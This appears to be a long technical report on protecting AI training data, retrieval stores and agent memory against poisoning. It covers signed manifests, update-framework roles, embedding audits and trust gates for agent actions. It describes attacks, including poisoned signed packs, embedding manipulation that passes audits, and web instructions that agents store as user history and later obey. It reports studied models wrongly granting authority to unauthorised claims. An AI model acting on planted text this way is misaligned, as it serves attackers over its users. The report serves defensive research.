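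With batches of 32 examples, authentication took up 41 percent of the time needed to load and prepare an image dataset on an ordinary processor, and 76 percent for a text dataset. On the GPU, the shares fell to 13 and 5 percent. However, each total is complete only after the last batch, when the model has already learned from the data. If the signature then fails, the company has to throw away the updated model. This is workable for a weekly update, as long as the company does not release the model before the check is finished. A model that learns while people are using it would already have acted on the poisoned data.

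### An early design for the whole training process

In 2021, the Microsoft researchers Stokes, England and Kane proposed signing everything that goes into a model. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* describes their system, VAMP, which they adapted from an earlier one for photographs and video. They wanted an alternative to statistical detection of poisoned data, which misses some attacks and raises false alarms.

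In VAMP, the creator of a dataset signs a manifest containing hashes of the examples and their labels. Others sign manifests for the training software, including its code, packages and containers (bundles of a program and everything it needs to run). The developer verifies all of these before training and then signs a manifest for the finished model, so that users can check the model before they run it. A manifest can also point to the manifests of earlier objects, so a fine-tuned model's manifest can point to those of the original model and the new training data.

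Training programs read large datasets in small groups of examples called minibatches, and developers often choose the minibatch size late, by experiment. If the manifest holds one hash per minibatch, its creator has to compute a separate set of hashes for every size that somebody might use. Gan and Ghodsi's system avoids this problem by hashing each example separately.

Like any system of signatures, VAMP depends on private keys being kept safe and certificate authorities being careful. It also assumes that the data was clean when its creator signed it, so it would not protect against poisoned text from an anonymous web page that the creator had collected in good faith. Stokes and colleagues expect the signer of a dataset to be easier to identify than the publisher of a photograph, because far fewer datasets are in circulation. This is reasonable for a few standard research collections but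 less so for a weekly update from hundreds of websites. VAMP is designed to stop someone who alters a dataset after signing. The researchers built it as a web service but did not test it against a poisoning attack.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a similar, more recent prototype, a training platform that records the hashes of the dataset, the model and other files in a signed list. The platform signs everything with a single key of its own, so the signature shows what the platform recorded, but not whether the dataset's creator approved the data.

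### Old versions, withheld updates and withdrawn keys

An attacker can also exploit out-of-date notices, because their signatures remain valid. Suppose the medicines regulator publishes all its notices as a signed collection, and in June it lowers a drug's maximum dose from 40 milligrams to 20. Hospitals download the collection from a mirror site that an attacker controls. The attacker can give a hospital the May edition again after it has installed the June one, which security researchers call a rollback or replay attack. Or the attacker can withhold the June edition and keep serving May's, which they call a freeze attack. In both cases the hospital's assistant states the old maximum dose. An attacker might also have a stolen key that the regulator has withdrawn, and a hospital that doesn't know about the withdrawal would accept anything signed with that key.

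Software distributors faced these problems first. After two researchers found security flaws in all the popular programs for installing Linux software, work began in 2009 on The Update Framework, an open specification for secure updates. The framework works the same way whatever the files contain, so a publisher could use it for medical notices as well as programs.

The framework divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys:

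- The root role signs the list of keys that hospitals should trust for the other roles.
- The targets role signs the hashes and sizes of the notices.
- The snapshot role signs the current version number of each targets file, so that an attacker can't mix files from different editions.
- The timestamp role signs a short-lived statement with the hash of the current snapshot file.

To look for an update, the hospital's program fetches the root, timestamp, snapshot and targets files in that order, then the notices. It checks the signatures and expiry date on each signed file and compares the version number with the one it has stored.

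Version numbers prevent rollbacks because a program that has installed edition 6 will reject edition 5. They don't protect a hospital that never received edition 6, so the framework also uses expiry dates. Once the old timestamp file expires, the program stops and reports a possible freeze attack. The Update Framework's *Security* page states the underlying principle that trust should expire unless somebody renews it.

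To withdraw a key, the root role issues a new root file without it. When the root keys themselves change, enough holders of the old keys and enough holders of the new ones must sign the new file. A hospital that has been offline for a year can therefore follow the changes one file at a time. An attacker can hide the new root file only until the hospital's existing one expires.

The roles are separate because some keys are easier to steal than others. A program has to re-sign the timestamp file regularly, so the timestamp key stays on a connected computer. A thief who copied it could make an old edition look current until that edition's snapshot file expired, but could not add a notice. The regulator can keep the root and targets keys offline and require, say, two signatures out of three. If a thief obtains that many root keys, safe recovery is nearly impossible.

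The publisher has to re-sign regularly even when nothing has changed, which is a burden. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this by far the most controversial part of the framework and describes the threat it addresses as narrow. A correction that never arrives is a serious danger for a hospital that relies on dose limits, but a timestamp that expires after a day would be useless for a device that receives updates on a memory stick every few months.

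### Signed knowledge packs on a Raspberry Pi

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, tested several of these ideas on a retrieval store. They work for a company that develops software in this field. They consider an assistant that runs with little or no internet access, such as on a ship or in a factory, and receives new documents as a "knowledge pack". Each pack contains the documents, a ready-made search index and a signed manifest.

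The assistant ran on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, with network access blocked. Its pack held 950 passages from 28 Wikipedia articles. The manifest listed SHA-256 hashes of the pack's files and was signed with Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme. To build the search index, a program has to turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that the assistant can find passages similar to a question.

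Computing the embeddings on the device took 28.8 minutes. Verifying the signature and hashes of a finished pack took about 4.5 milliseconds, though the files were already in memory, and loading the pack took another 2.7 seconds. It therefore makes sense for a publisher to build the pack on a faster machine, so that each device only has to check and load it. The device then relies on the publisher for the index as well as the text.

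The researchers next compared two ways of checking a pack. The simple verifier accepted a signature from any key in the device's store and compared the hashes. The layered verifier used only the key named in the manifest and refused it if the publisher had revoked it. It also required a higher sequence number than that of the installed pack, an expiry date in the future, and an index built for the device's own embedding model. Both accepted a valid new pack. They differed on six of the nine attacks:

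| Pack offered to the device | Signature and hashes only | Layered checks | Reason for the layered rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pack | Accepted | Rejected | Sequence number not higher |
| Current version issued again | Accepted | Rejected | Sequence number not higher |
| Expired pack | Accepted | Rejected | Expiry date passed |
| Pack built for another embedding model | Accepted | Rejected | Incompatible index |
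| Pack signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected | Named key revoked |
| Pack signed with a revoked key but naming the current one | Accepted | Rejected | Signature invalid for the named key |
| Pack signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected | Named key not in the store |
| Pack with a modified passage | Rejected | Rejected | Passage file does not match its hash |
| Pack with an index from another build | Rejected | Rejected | Index file does not match its hash |

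The extra checks cost almost nothing. The median time for the valid pack was 4.55 milliseconds with them and 4.53 without.

The researchers included the sixth attack in the table because it defeated their first version of the layered verifier. That version tried the signature against every key in the store, including the revoked one, and then checked whether the key named in the manifest had been revoked. An attacker with the revoked key could therefore sign a pack and name the current key in the manifest. The device accepted the pack because the signature was valid under the revoked key and the current key had not been revoked. The researchers found the mistake during a review, corrected it and repeated all the tests. The Go version of The Update Framework had a similar problem. According to the security firm Cybersecurity Help, it did not check properly for rollback, so an attacker could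 make users install older software. In both cases the design was sound but the implementation was wrong, so anyone who builds such a verifier should test it with packs that it ought to refuse.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested nine attacks, but they assumed without testing that an attacker could not reset the stored sequence number, that news of revoked keys reached the device securely, and that the device loaded exactly the bytes it had checked. The expiry check also depends on the device's clock. If the clock is wrong, the device can still use sequence numbers to reject old packs, but it can't tell that somebody is withholding a newer one.

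### A poisoned pack with a valid signature

In their last experiment, the researchers poisoned a pack before signing it. They chose 30 questions that the assistant, using a model with 3 billion parameters, had answered correctly. For each question they wrote five short passages that repeated the question and gave a wrong answer. They added these 150 passages to the original 950 and signed the result with the publisher's current key. Both verifiers accepted the pack because it was new, unexpired, compatible and correctly signed.

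Correct answers fell from 30 to zero. The assistant gave the attacker's answer to 14 of the questions, declined to answer 15 and gave another wrong answer to one. The model received three passages with each question, and on average 2.9 of them were poisoned.

The assistant had further checks that did not depend on signatures, but these stopped only one of the 14 planted answers. One check withholds an answer when the best passage is not similar enough to the question. The poisoned passages repeated the question, so they scored 0.80 on average, above the threshold of 0.50. In another check, a small language model estimates the probability that a passage supports the answer. It rightly gave the planted answers a high probability, 0.92 on average, because the passages did state them. A better model would probably have done the same. The one rejection came from a program that looks for the answer's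 exact words in the passages.

An editor might well have noticed the 150 poisoned passages, which were written to the same pattern. They made up a large part of this pack, so the experiment does not show how few would have been enough. But the assistant chooses passages by their similarity to the question, so more honest passages would probably not have crowded out the poisoned ones. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis conclude that the publisher has to examine and test the contents before signing.

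### Official guidance and dataset fingerprints

Government agencies recommend many of these measures. The US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations to sign the original version of any data they use for training or fine-tuning, and to have anyone who changes the data sign the new version. They want these signatures to withstand future quantum computers, which Ed25519 signatures would not. They also recommend keeping the data in a signed database that only allows additions, and verifying the database's certificate at every training run. If that check fails, they advise aborting the training and auditing the whole database.

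None of the agencies' ten general practices requires a sequence number or an expiry date, although a database that only allows additions would help an organisation notice that a newer version exists. The agencies also suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples. Experiments that Souly and colleagues published five months later give little reason to rely on that advice.

For pages crawled from the open web, which have no approved version to hash, the agencies suggest trusting a claim only if it appears on many different sites. An organisation that lacks the resources to examine such data should not use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists.

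*Data Provenance*, part of a guide from the US research organisation RAND, is much less substantial. It recommends that retrieval systems use only vetted documents and lists hashes, signatures and certificates among the ways to check them, relying largely on claims by commercial firms. It also suggests scoring documents using signals such as citation counts, the author's institution and how well the text fits the topic. Fit is a poor guide to trustworthiness, because the poisoned passages on the Raspberry Pi fitted their questions extremely well.

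A different kind of tool compares whole datasets without storing them. *Datasig* describes a prototype that the security company Trail of Bits released in May 2025. The program uses a method called MinHash to reduce a dataset to a fingerprint of 400 numbers. In its basic form, the method applies 400 hash functions to every item and keeps the smallest result from each function. The more items two datasets share, the more of these numbers match, so the proportion that match is an estimate of the overlap. In a test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the program estimated the overlap between the full training set and half of it at 52.5 percent, when the true figure was 50 percent.

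These fingerprints can't replace a manifest. If an attacker added 250 documents to a collection of 10 million, all 400 numbers in its fingerprint would stay the same about 99 times out of 100, whereas a manifest would reveal the addition every time. Fingerprints are also unsigned, so a company would have to sign them separately to show who made them. They are more useful after an attack, when a company has found poison in one model's training data and wants to know which of its other models were trained on much the same collection.

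## Keeping the origin record through chunking, embedding and summarising

A signed manifest protects the files in a collection, but a model rarely reads those files directly. Programs first extract the text, remove repeated material and cut the rest into short passages. A language model may then summarise the passages, and an embedding model turns them into lists of numbers for searching. Each step produces new data that the publisher's signature does not cover.

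Suppose the medicines regulator signs a 40-page safety report as a PDF. One sentence gives a drug's maximum daily dose as 40 milligrams, and the next lowers it to 20 for patients with kidney disease. The hospital wants its assistant to answer questions from this report and wants to be able to trace any answer back to the regulator.

### One signed report in five steps

Because the regulator signed only the PDF, each step needs an attestation of its own:

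| Step | Result | Does the regulator's signature verify? | What the new attestation has to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Plain text of the report | No | Hashes of the PDF and the text, and the program's version and settings |
| Deduplication | One copy of each text | No, but the text is the same as after extraction | Which copies the program compared, where each came from and which one it kept |
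| Chunking | Passages of a few hundred words | No, unless the regulator signed each passage | Hash of the full text, and the position of each passage in it |
| Summarising | New text written by a model | No | Hashes of everything the model read, the model's version and its instructions |
| Embedding | A list of numbers for each passage | No | Hash of the passage, and the embedding model's version and settings |

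Deduplication can lose the record of a document's origin even when the text stays the same. If a news site has copied the report and the program keeps the site's copy, the hospital is left with text that nobody signed. Programs that also remove near-duplicates are riskier, because they might keep a copy that says 400 milligrams instead of 40 and discard the real report. The program should keep the copy with the best record of origin.

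Chunking can separate the two sentences about the dose. A passage that contains only the first is genuine but would mislead a doctor whose patient has kidney disease. If the attestation gives the passage's position, a reader can at least find the sentence that follows. The regulator could also divide the report into passages itself and sign the root of a hash tree over them, so the hospital could verify each passage separately.

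### Signing the steps that anyone can repeat

Extraction, deduplication and chunking are ordinary programs. With the same input, version and settings, they should produce the same output every time. The operator can therefore sign a statement of this form for each step:

attestation = Sign(operator's key, [H(input), program and settings, H(output)])

To check a passage, an auditor finds the attestation whose output hash matches the passage, then uses its input hash to find the step that produced that input. The auditor repeats this back to the PDF and verifies the regulator's signature on it. An auditor who does not trust the operator can rerun the programs and compare the hashes. This would expose a false attestation but not a faulty program, because a program that drops footnotes will drop them again and produce the same hash.

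Software companies already sign the steps of building a program in this way, using frameworks such as in-toto and SLSA. Ouyang and Hou (2026) point out in *Memlineage* that these frameworks cover finished files, not text that a language model writes while a system is running. Signed records are also rare in AI agents. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found little reporting of records protected against tampering.

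Summaries are harder to check because a model may word the same summary differently each time. The hospital can sign a statement recording which model wrote a summary and which passages it was given, but the summary might wrongly give 40 milligrams as the limit for everyone. Wang and colleagues distinguish between a source that influenced a text and one that supports it. The hospital's statement is evidence only that the passages may have influenced the summary.

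### How an agent's notes lose their origin

The problem is worse when a model writes notes for itself. An agent with persistent memory summarises what it has read and heard, and it may leave out that a statement came from a stranger's web page. Xu, Xiao and colleagues call this provenance laundering in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026). In their example, a web page contains an instruction to resume a certain workflow when setting up monitoring. The agent saves this as one of the user's own workflows, and in a later session it treats the note as evidence of what the user wants.

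The tests covered six older open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters. In scenarios based on AgentDojo, a standard test for agents that use tools, the models rewrote between 95.8 and 100 percent of the planted material as user history or something equally authoritative. This did not always cause immediate harm. With one model, 99 percent of the notes had lost their true origin, but only 8.3 percent of the attacks succeeded. A filter for injected instructions made no difference to notes written by the largest Qwen model, because the rewriting had already removed the suspicious wording.

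Newer models seem to do this less often, although the tests are not directly comparable. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. In one history of each pair the user stated a claim, and in the other the same claim came only from a source with no authority on the matter, such as a third party's report. They tested seven models on these histories, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with seven sets of instructions for writing memories. In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, the model stored some of the unauthorised claims as if they had more authority than their source gave them. In the remaining combination, it stored none of those claims.

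On average, the models gave too much authority to 17.8 percent of the unauthorised claims, kept 8.2 percent with their source and left out the other 74 percent. Much of the apparent safety therefore came from leaving claims out. When the team told the models to keep the claim but left the instructions otherwise neutral, the share given too much authority rose from 21.6 to 55.8 percent.

The team then gave the models notes without any source and asked them to carry out a task. The models took the unauthorised action in 50.3 percent of cases and the authorised one in 49.4 percent, so they could not tell the two apart. Naming the source in the text of the note reduced unauthorised actions only to 40.5 percent. Attaching an accurate label separately reduced them to 5.8 percent, and doing both reduced them to 2.7 percent.

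The label also has to come from a place the attacker cannot write to. In the design by Xu, Xiao and colleagues, the software around the model assigns the label based on the channel the text arrived through, and ignores phrases in the text itself, such as "user-confirmed". No attack succeeded while these labels were intact. When the researchers forged 10 percent of the records of user confirmation, 8.8 percent of attacks succeeded.

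### Trusting a summary no more than its worst source

Software can assign such labels by tracking taint, the mark of untrusted origin that passes to everything derived from a document. This is fairly simple in an ordinary program, because copying a marked value also copies the mark. But a language model can paraphrase or translate a text until no recognisable piece of it remains, as *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains. The text can also influence which action an agent takes without any of its content appearing in the output.

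The cautious solution is to ignore the output and look only at what the model read:

trust(output) = min(trust(input 1), ..., trust(input n))

If the hospital's model summarises the signed report together with a forum post, the summary is no more trusted than the post. The same rule applies to translations and to facts that a model extracts into a knowledge graph. In experiments, poisoned wording has reached answers through such graphs. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) apply the rule to every model response, but acknowledge that it may be too strict. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) goes further and treats everything a model writes after reading an untrusted source as tainted until a separate procedure clears it. The paper's justification is that no general method can decide whether a text influenced a model's later decisions.

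If the system records every input, the rule misses no untrusted source, but it can soon leave almost everything untrusted. If the model later combines the hospital's summary with a second signed report, the new overview is also untrusted, even if the forum post contributed nothing to it. Trust can only fall from one summary to the next, so each mixed summary spreads the untrusted label further, a problem security researchers call label creep.

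Zhan and colleagues measured an extreme version in which they gave every note the lowest label of any source in the conversation it came from. Unauthorised actions fell to 5.1 percent, but so did authorised ones. Nearly all the remaining actions of both kinds came from one small model that often ignored the labels.

If a merged note takes the lowest trust level of its parts, a user's own words can become untrusted. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) ran six current models as office assistants through 60 simulated sessions. Every five sessions, the software merged notes on the same topic under this rule. A user's statement merged with an outside note became untrusted and eventually expired. With no attacker present, 55 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 130 exchanges with the simulated user concerned details the user had already supplied.

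A second version enforced the labels and never merged trusted notes with untrusted ones, and the user did not have to repeat anything. But each legitimate fact from outside still required one question or confirmation. The assistants correctly completed 86 percent of requests without involving the user, whichever model they used, compared with 89 to 100 percent without any defence.

Labelling individual claims instead of whole conversations avoids much of this loss. Zhan and colleagues had a model identify the message that supported each note, and a fixed rule then assigned a label according to who had sent that message. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, while authorised actions went from 139 to 140. The method depends on the model identifying the right message. It agreed with the reference labels for 98.7 percent of the notes, but the attackers in this test were not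 trying to mislead it.

### Estimating which inputs mattered

A more ambitious approach is to estimate which inputs influenced an output and pass on only their labels. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined calls to language models in programs from 2,103 groups of related open-source projects. They found that 12 to 14 percent of the inputs had no visible effect on the output, so the cautious rule would pass on their labels unnecessarily.

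Their tool examines attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier parts of a text when it produces the next word. They proved that a small change to an input cannot affect the output unless attention carries it there. They also proved that an input which gets very little attention can still decide the answer, so low attention is not proof of safety. The tool therefore learns from labelled examples where to set its threshold. When set to miss about 1 percent of real influences, it removed 43.9 to 65.6 percent of the unnecessary labels. The 1 percent applies to calls similar to those examples, and an attacker has good reason to write documents that differ from them.

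MemLineage, the system that Ouyang and Hou built, combines estimates of influence with signatures. Each note in an agent's memory has a signed entry that contains:

- the text, the writer and the time of writing
- hashes of the original source and of everything in the model's input at that moment
- a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external)
- a list of "parents", the earlier entries that the model had in front of it
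- a weight from 0 to 1 for each parent, which estimates its influence on the note

The system adds every entry to a hash tree that only allows additions, so even a deletion leaves a record. It calculates the level of a new note from the parents whose weight is above a threshold, τ:

level(note) = the highest level among parents with weight > τ

Higher numbers mean less trust, so this is the cautious rule applied only to parents that seem to matter. Suppose τ is 0.3 and the hospital's summary has two parents, the regulator's report at level 0 and the forum post at level 3. If the post's weight is 0.5, the summary gets level 3. If the post's weight is 0.2, the system ignores the post and the summary counts as trusted.

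Ouyang and Hou simulated three attacks to compare MemLineage with two alternatives, signatures alone and no defence. In the first attack, the attacker planted a note signed with an unknown key. In the second, a poisoned note signed with the agent's own key entered memory. In the third, the agent read an untrusted document and wrote the harmful note itself. MemLineage stopped all three attacks, while signatures alone stopped only the first, because the agent's signature on the other two notes was genuine.

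Those tests followed a fixed script without a real language model and gave every parent a weight of 1. They show the value of recording parents but provide little evidence about whether the weights are accurate. In a test with a real model, GPT-5.3-Codex summarised a poisoned document in one session and read only the summary in the next. The attack succeeded in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true success rate under MemLineage could still be as high as 16 percent.

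Ouyang and Hou also tested 13 legitimate actions, such as bank transfers, for which the agent's input mixed trusted and untrusted material. A rule that marked the whole input as untrusted blocked all 13. With a finer check that looked up the origin of each value, such as the recipient of a transfer, the agent completed nine, and the check let none of the attacker's values through.

The weights are the weakest part of the design. In one simulation, a second model's estimate of each parent's influence started at 0.9 and fell by 30 percent with every further summary, giving weights of 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.5 the taint disappeared at the third summary, and with 0.3 at the fifth. An attacker could also surround the harmful text with trusted material to lower its weight, or get the agent to save a note without listing its parents. MemLineage treats a note as trusted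 if no parent is above the threshold, so repeated summarising and these two methods all work against the default settings.

Stricter settings stopped them in the simulation. One setting blocks any sensitive action based on a note without parents, including actions based on something the user told the agent directly. Writing an entry takes about 0.2 milliseconds and checking one takes less than 0.1, so speed is not an obstacle.

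### Honest text with a false embedding

The last step in the hospital's process creates a different gap. The knowledge packs in the Raspberry Pi experiments came with ready-made embeddings. The signature covers both the embeddings and the text, but it does not show that they match. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) examines what happens when they do not.

An assistant searches by measuring the angle between a question's embedding and each passage's embedding, and it treats a smaller angle as greater similarity. An attacker who controls the publisher's systems can change a passage's embedding to match a chosen question without changing its text, so an editor who reads the passage will find nothing wrong with it.

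An auditor can compute the embeddings again and compare them, but the results differ slightly even without tampering. Computers round numbers after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Embeddings from two types of processor differed by an angle of at most 0.04 degrees, but some devices use less precise 8-bit arithmetic to save time. To accept nearly all untampered results from one 8-bit set-up, the audit had to tolerate differences of up to 25.3 degrees.

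An attacker can use whatever the audit tolerates. Suppose the right passage is 30 degrees from a question and the next-best passage is 35 degrees away. If the audit tolerates more than 5 degrees, the attacker can turn the second embedding towards the question until it ranks first. In general, the attack can succeed when:

angle to nearest wrong passage − angle to right passage < tolerated angle

Across five document collections and two embedding models, the median difference was only 2.1 to 7.4 degrees. On a standard set of questions about Wikipedia articles, a tolerance of 2.6 degrees exposed 25 percent of questions with one embedding model and 17 percent with the other. A tolerance of 25.3 degrees exposed at least 98 percent. The hospital could calculate its own figures from its documents and questions without staging an attack.

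Many databases also compress embeddings to save space. Product quantisation, a common method, splits each embedding into parts and replaces every part with the number of the closest entry in a codebook. This can change an embedding's direction by 23 to 40 degrees, so an audit that compares angles has to allow large differences. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis attacked an index of this kind with 57,638 documents, built with the widely used search library FAISS. All 60 of their altered embeddings passed the audit, and 15 of them put the attacker's document first for the chosen question.

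They also measured the effect on answers from a Raspberry Pi. They added a note saying the requested information was not in the collection, and assumed an editor had approved it. With its correct embedding, the note would not have reached the model. When the audit tolerated 25.3 degrees, the attacker could get the note into the model's input for 94 of 100 questions. Correct answers fell from 75 to 39, and refusals rose from 13 to 50. With a tolerance of 2.6 degrees, the note reached the model for only two questions, and 74 answers were correct.

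The simplest remedy is for the device to discard the embeddings in the pack and compute its own. This took the Raspberry Pi 73 seconds for 1,745 passages, using a smaller embedding model than in the earlier experiment.

For compressed databases, the researchers propose comparing the codes instead of the angles. The auditor computes the embedding from the text, compresses it with a trusted codebook and checks whether the result matches the stored codes. Compression removes tiny differences, much as 0.31412 and 0.31413 both round to 0.31. If a value lies so close to a boundary that correctly working computers might round it differently, the auditor accepts either of the two neighbouring codes. The auditor then replaces the stored codes with its own so that a dishonest publisher can't exploit this leeway.

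In tests on three hardware platforms, this method accepted every unaltered embedding once the researchers had set the width of the boundary zone for each model and format. It also caught all 60 altered embeddings in the FAISS index. The auditor could replace every code without comparing it first, but then nobody would notice any tampering.

The hospital must not take the codebook from the party it is checking, because a false codebook would make false codes look correct. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis recommend that the signed manifest include the codebook's hash and the exact version and settings of the embedding model. Their check does not cover the links between neighbouring embeddings that many large databases use to speed up searches. These links depend on more than the text, so an auditor cannot verify them in the same way.

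## Admission rules for agent memory and retrieval stores

Labelling a note as untrusted offers protection only if a program acts on the label. A trust gate is a rule for doing this, and it uses the note's origin to determine whether the system may store the note, show it to the model or use it in an action.

Suppose the hospital also runs an agent that orders supplies and pays invoices. In March the agent reads an email that appears to come from a glove manufacturer and gives a new bank account number. The agent saves the number in its memory. In May a manager asks it to pay the manufacturer's latest invoice. Suppliers sometimes change banks, so the email may be genuine, but a fraudster could have sent the same text.

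### A gate in front of the agent's actions

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes a gate for such cases. When the agent writes a note, software outside the model labels it by the channel the text came through. Anything the manager types counts as user input, a reply from the hospital's supplier register over an authenticated connection counts as trusted tool output, and emails and web pages count as untrusted.

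The software also sets what each note may do when it stores the note. The agent can act on notes from users and trusted tools, but it can use its own notes only to inform its answers. Untrusted notes carry no authority, though the agent may quote them with their source. A summary of an untrusted email is also labelled untrusted, as is the output of a trusted tool that received untrusted input.

A second check takes place when the agent tries to act. The gate looks at the value that matters, here the account number, and applies these rules in order:

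- If no untrusted note supplied the number, the payment goes ahead.
- If at least two independent trusted sources confirm it, such as the supplier register and the bank, the payment goes ahead.
- If the manager approves this exact payment, it goes ahead once.
- Otherwise the gate refuses.

The manager's approval covers the tool, the account number, the amount and the time, so a fraudster can't substitute another account afterwards. In *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) similarly tie each approval to a hash of one specific action. They trace an attack on OpenClaw, an agent that runs continuously, in which untrusted text becomes a scheduled job that does damage later, with no attacker present. They have built part of their provenance gate but have not yet reported experiments.

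Louck tested the first design on eight models with simulated payments, purchases and data transfers. Some attacks planted a harmful note directly. Others disguised the note's origin by getting the agent to summarise it or a trusted tool to repeat it, or by planting several notes that agreed with each other. Without a defence, 84 percent of the direct attacks and 68 percent of the disguised ones succeeded. Scoring the text for trustworthiness stopped the direct attacks but made no difference to the disguised ones. A defence that traced each note back to its sources reduced the success rate of disguised attacks to 47 percent. With the gate, none of 768 attempts succeeded, and the agent could still take every legitimate action that trusted sources confirmed.

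Removing the origin labels from the gate let attacks succeed as often as with no defence. The gate stayed secure without the ways to confirm an untrusted value, but the agent then completed 77 percent of its tasks instead of 96.

Louck also used a model checker, a program that explores every possible state of a small system, and found no violation of the rules in 3,270 states. That result assumes the labels are correct. If an attacker takes over the supplier register, the gate will label a false account number as trusted and allow the payment at once. The requirement for two sources doesn't help, because it applies only to values from untrusted notes.

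The gate also protects only actions, so an untrusted note can still influence what the agent tells a user. If a doctor asks about a maximum dose, a wrong answer alone can harm a patient. Retrieval stores and shared memories therefore need a rule about which texts may reach the model.

### Signed notes and repeated sampling

*SMSR* (Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval; Sharma, 2026) proposes such a rule for an agent whose memory many people share. The attackers Sharma considers include an intruder who can add notes directly to the database, for instance through a badly configured cloud folder, and a registered user who gets false notes into the memory through ordinary conversation.

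Against the intruder, the design uses an HMAC. A signing service holds a secret key, K, and computes a tag for every note that arrives through the agent's normal writing route:

tag = HMAC(K, content ‖ session ‖ time)

The symbol ‖ means that the three items are joined end to end. Before searching the memory for a question, the software recomputes each tag and ignores any note whose tag is missing or wrong. Because the tag covers the session and the time as well as the content, an intruder without K also can't make an old note look recent. But Sharma assumes the intruder can only add notes, and the tags would not reveal a deletion.

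Sharma recommends keeping the signing key in secure hardware and replacing it every 30 to 90 days. Replacing the key makes all earlier notes invalid, so a company that wants to keep them could check each old tag and then sign the note again with the new key.

Tags don't stop the registered user, whose notes go through the signing service like everyone else's. For this attacker, the design limits how much influence any one note can have:

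1. The software finds the m correctly tagged notes that are most similar to the question.
2. It picks k of them at random, and the model answers from those alone.
3. It repeats this n times, with a new random selection each time.
4. A second model, the judge, classifies each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer from the most common class.

A poisoned note can affect only the runs that include it, so it can change the result of the vote only if it appears in enough of them.

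### How likely a poisoned note is to win

Suppose t of the m candidates are poisoned. The probability that a run includes none of them is

p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Sharma assumes the worst case, in which every run with a poisoned note produces the attacker's answer. The probability that the attacker wins a majority of the n runs is then at most

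δ = Σ C(n, i) × (1 − p)^i × p^(n − i), summed over every i greater than n/2

Sharma uses 20 candidates, 5 notes per run and 5 runs. With one poisoned note, p is 15/20, or 0.75, so each run has a 25 percent chance of including it. The attacker needs at least three of the five runs:

δ = 10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ = 0.088 + 0.015 + 0.001 = 0.104

The attack therefore succeeds at most 10.4 percent of the time. This limit rises quickly with more poisoned notes:

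| Poisoned notes among the 20 candidates | Chance that a run includes none | Upper limit on attack success | Candidates needed for a limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 10.4% | 21 |
| 2 | 55.3% | 40.2% | 39 |
| 3 | 39.9% | 68.4% | 57 |

The guarantee is useful mainly against a single poisoned note. Sharma suggests limiting how many notes each user can add and rejecting near-copies. The system could also consider more candidates, but with 20 candidates, an honest note also appears in only a quarter of the runs. If it is the only note that contains the answer, it has the same 10.4 percent chance of reaching three runs. The method therefore suits questions that several notes can answer.

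Sharma found that the vote has to compare the meaning of the answers rather than their wording. In one test, the attacker's answer won in 93 percent of cases when the software counted identical wordings, but in 13 percent when the judge classified the same answers. The false claim was worded much the same way each time, while honest answers varied, so a minority of poisoned runs could win when identical wordings were counted.

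The judge is harder to provide outside an experiment. Sharma's questions concerned a fictional company's policies, so a judge could recognise a wrong answer only if someone supplied the right one. A hospital has no such answer key, and if it had one it could simply discard the wrong answers. The hospital could instead have the judge group answers that mean the same thing. To keep the guarantee, the system should then answer only if at least three of the five runs agree, because honest runs may split between the right answer and "I don't know".

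### What happened in the trials

Sharma tested the design on 15 questions, such as how large an expense must be to require the finance chief's approval. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered from a memory of genuine company policies, to which the attacker added plausible false ones.

Without a defence, false notes that had no tag succeeded in 93 to 100 percent of cases. With a filter for suspicious keywords and unusual text, they still succeeded in 87 to 100 percent. Checking the tags reduced this to zero, whatever the wording, because untagged notes never reached the model.

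Checking the tags made almost no difference when a registered user added the false notes, because the tags were valid. With the vote and 20 honest notes in the memory, one false note succeeded in 8.0 percent of 450 trials, just below the calculated limit of 10.4 percent. The figure was the same with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With only 10 honest notes, one false note succeeded in 37.8 percent of trials and three succeeded in 92.7 percent. An agent with little in its memory is therefore much easier to poison. When an attack failed, the agent did not always answer correctly, since runs without the false note often produced some version of "I don't know".

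Without an attack, the model answered 90 percent of questions correctly, both with no defence and with tags alone. The vote reduced this to 85 percent when the memory held 10 notes. The vote also takes ten model calls per question instead of one, although running them in parallel keeps the response time to about double.

A simpler defence did slightly better against a single false note, with an attack success rate of 3.8 percent. It compared the model's answers with and without the memory, and used the answer without it if the two differed. But the model's only information about a fictional company comes from the memory, so this check would probably reject honest notes as well. It also offers no calculated limit, and Sharma argues that no deterministic filter based only on the text can offer one.

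### Why the signing service also signs poison

In most of these trials, Sharma put the false notes directly into the memory. In a final test, the attacker only talked to the agent. The agent recorded the false claims in its own notes and sent them to the signing service, which tagged them as it would any other notes.

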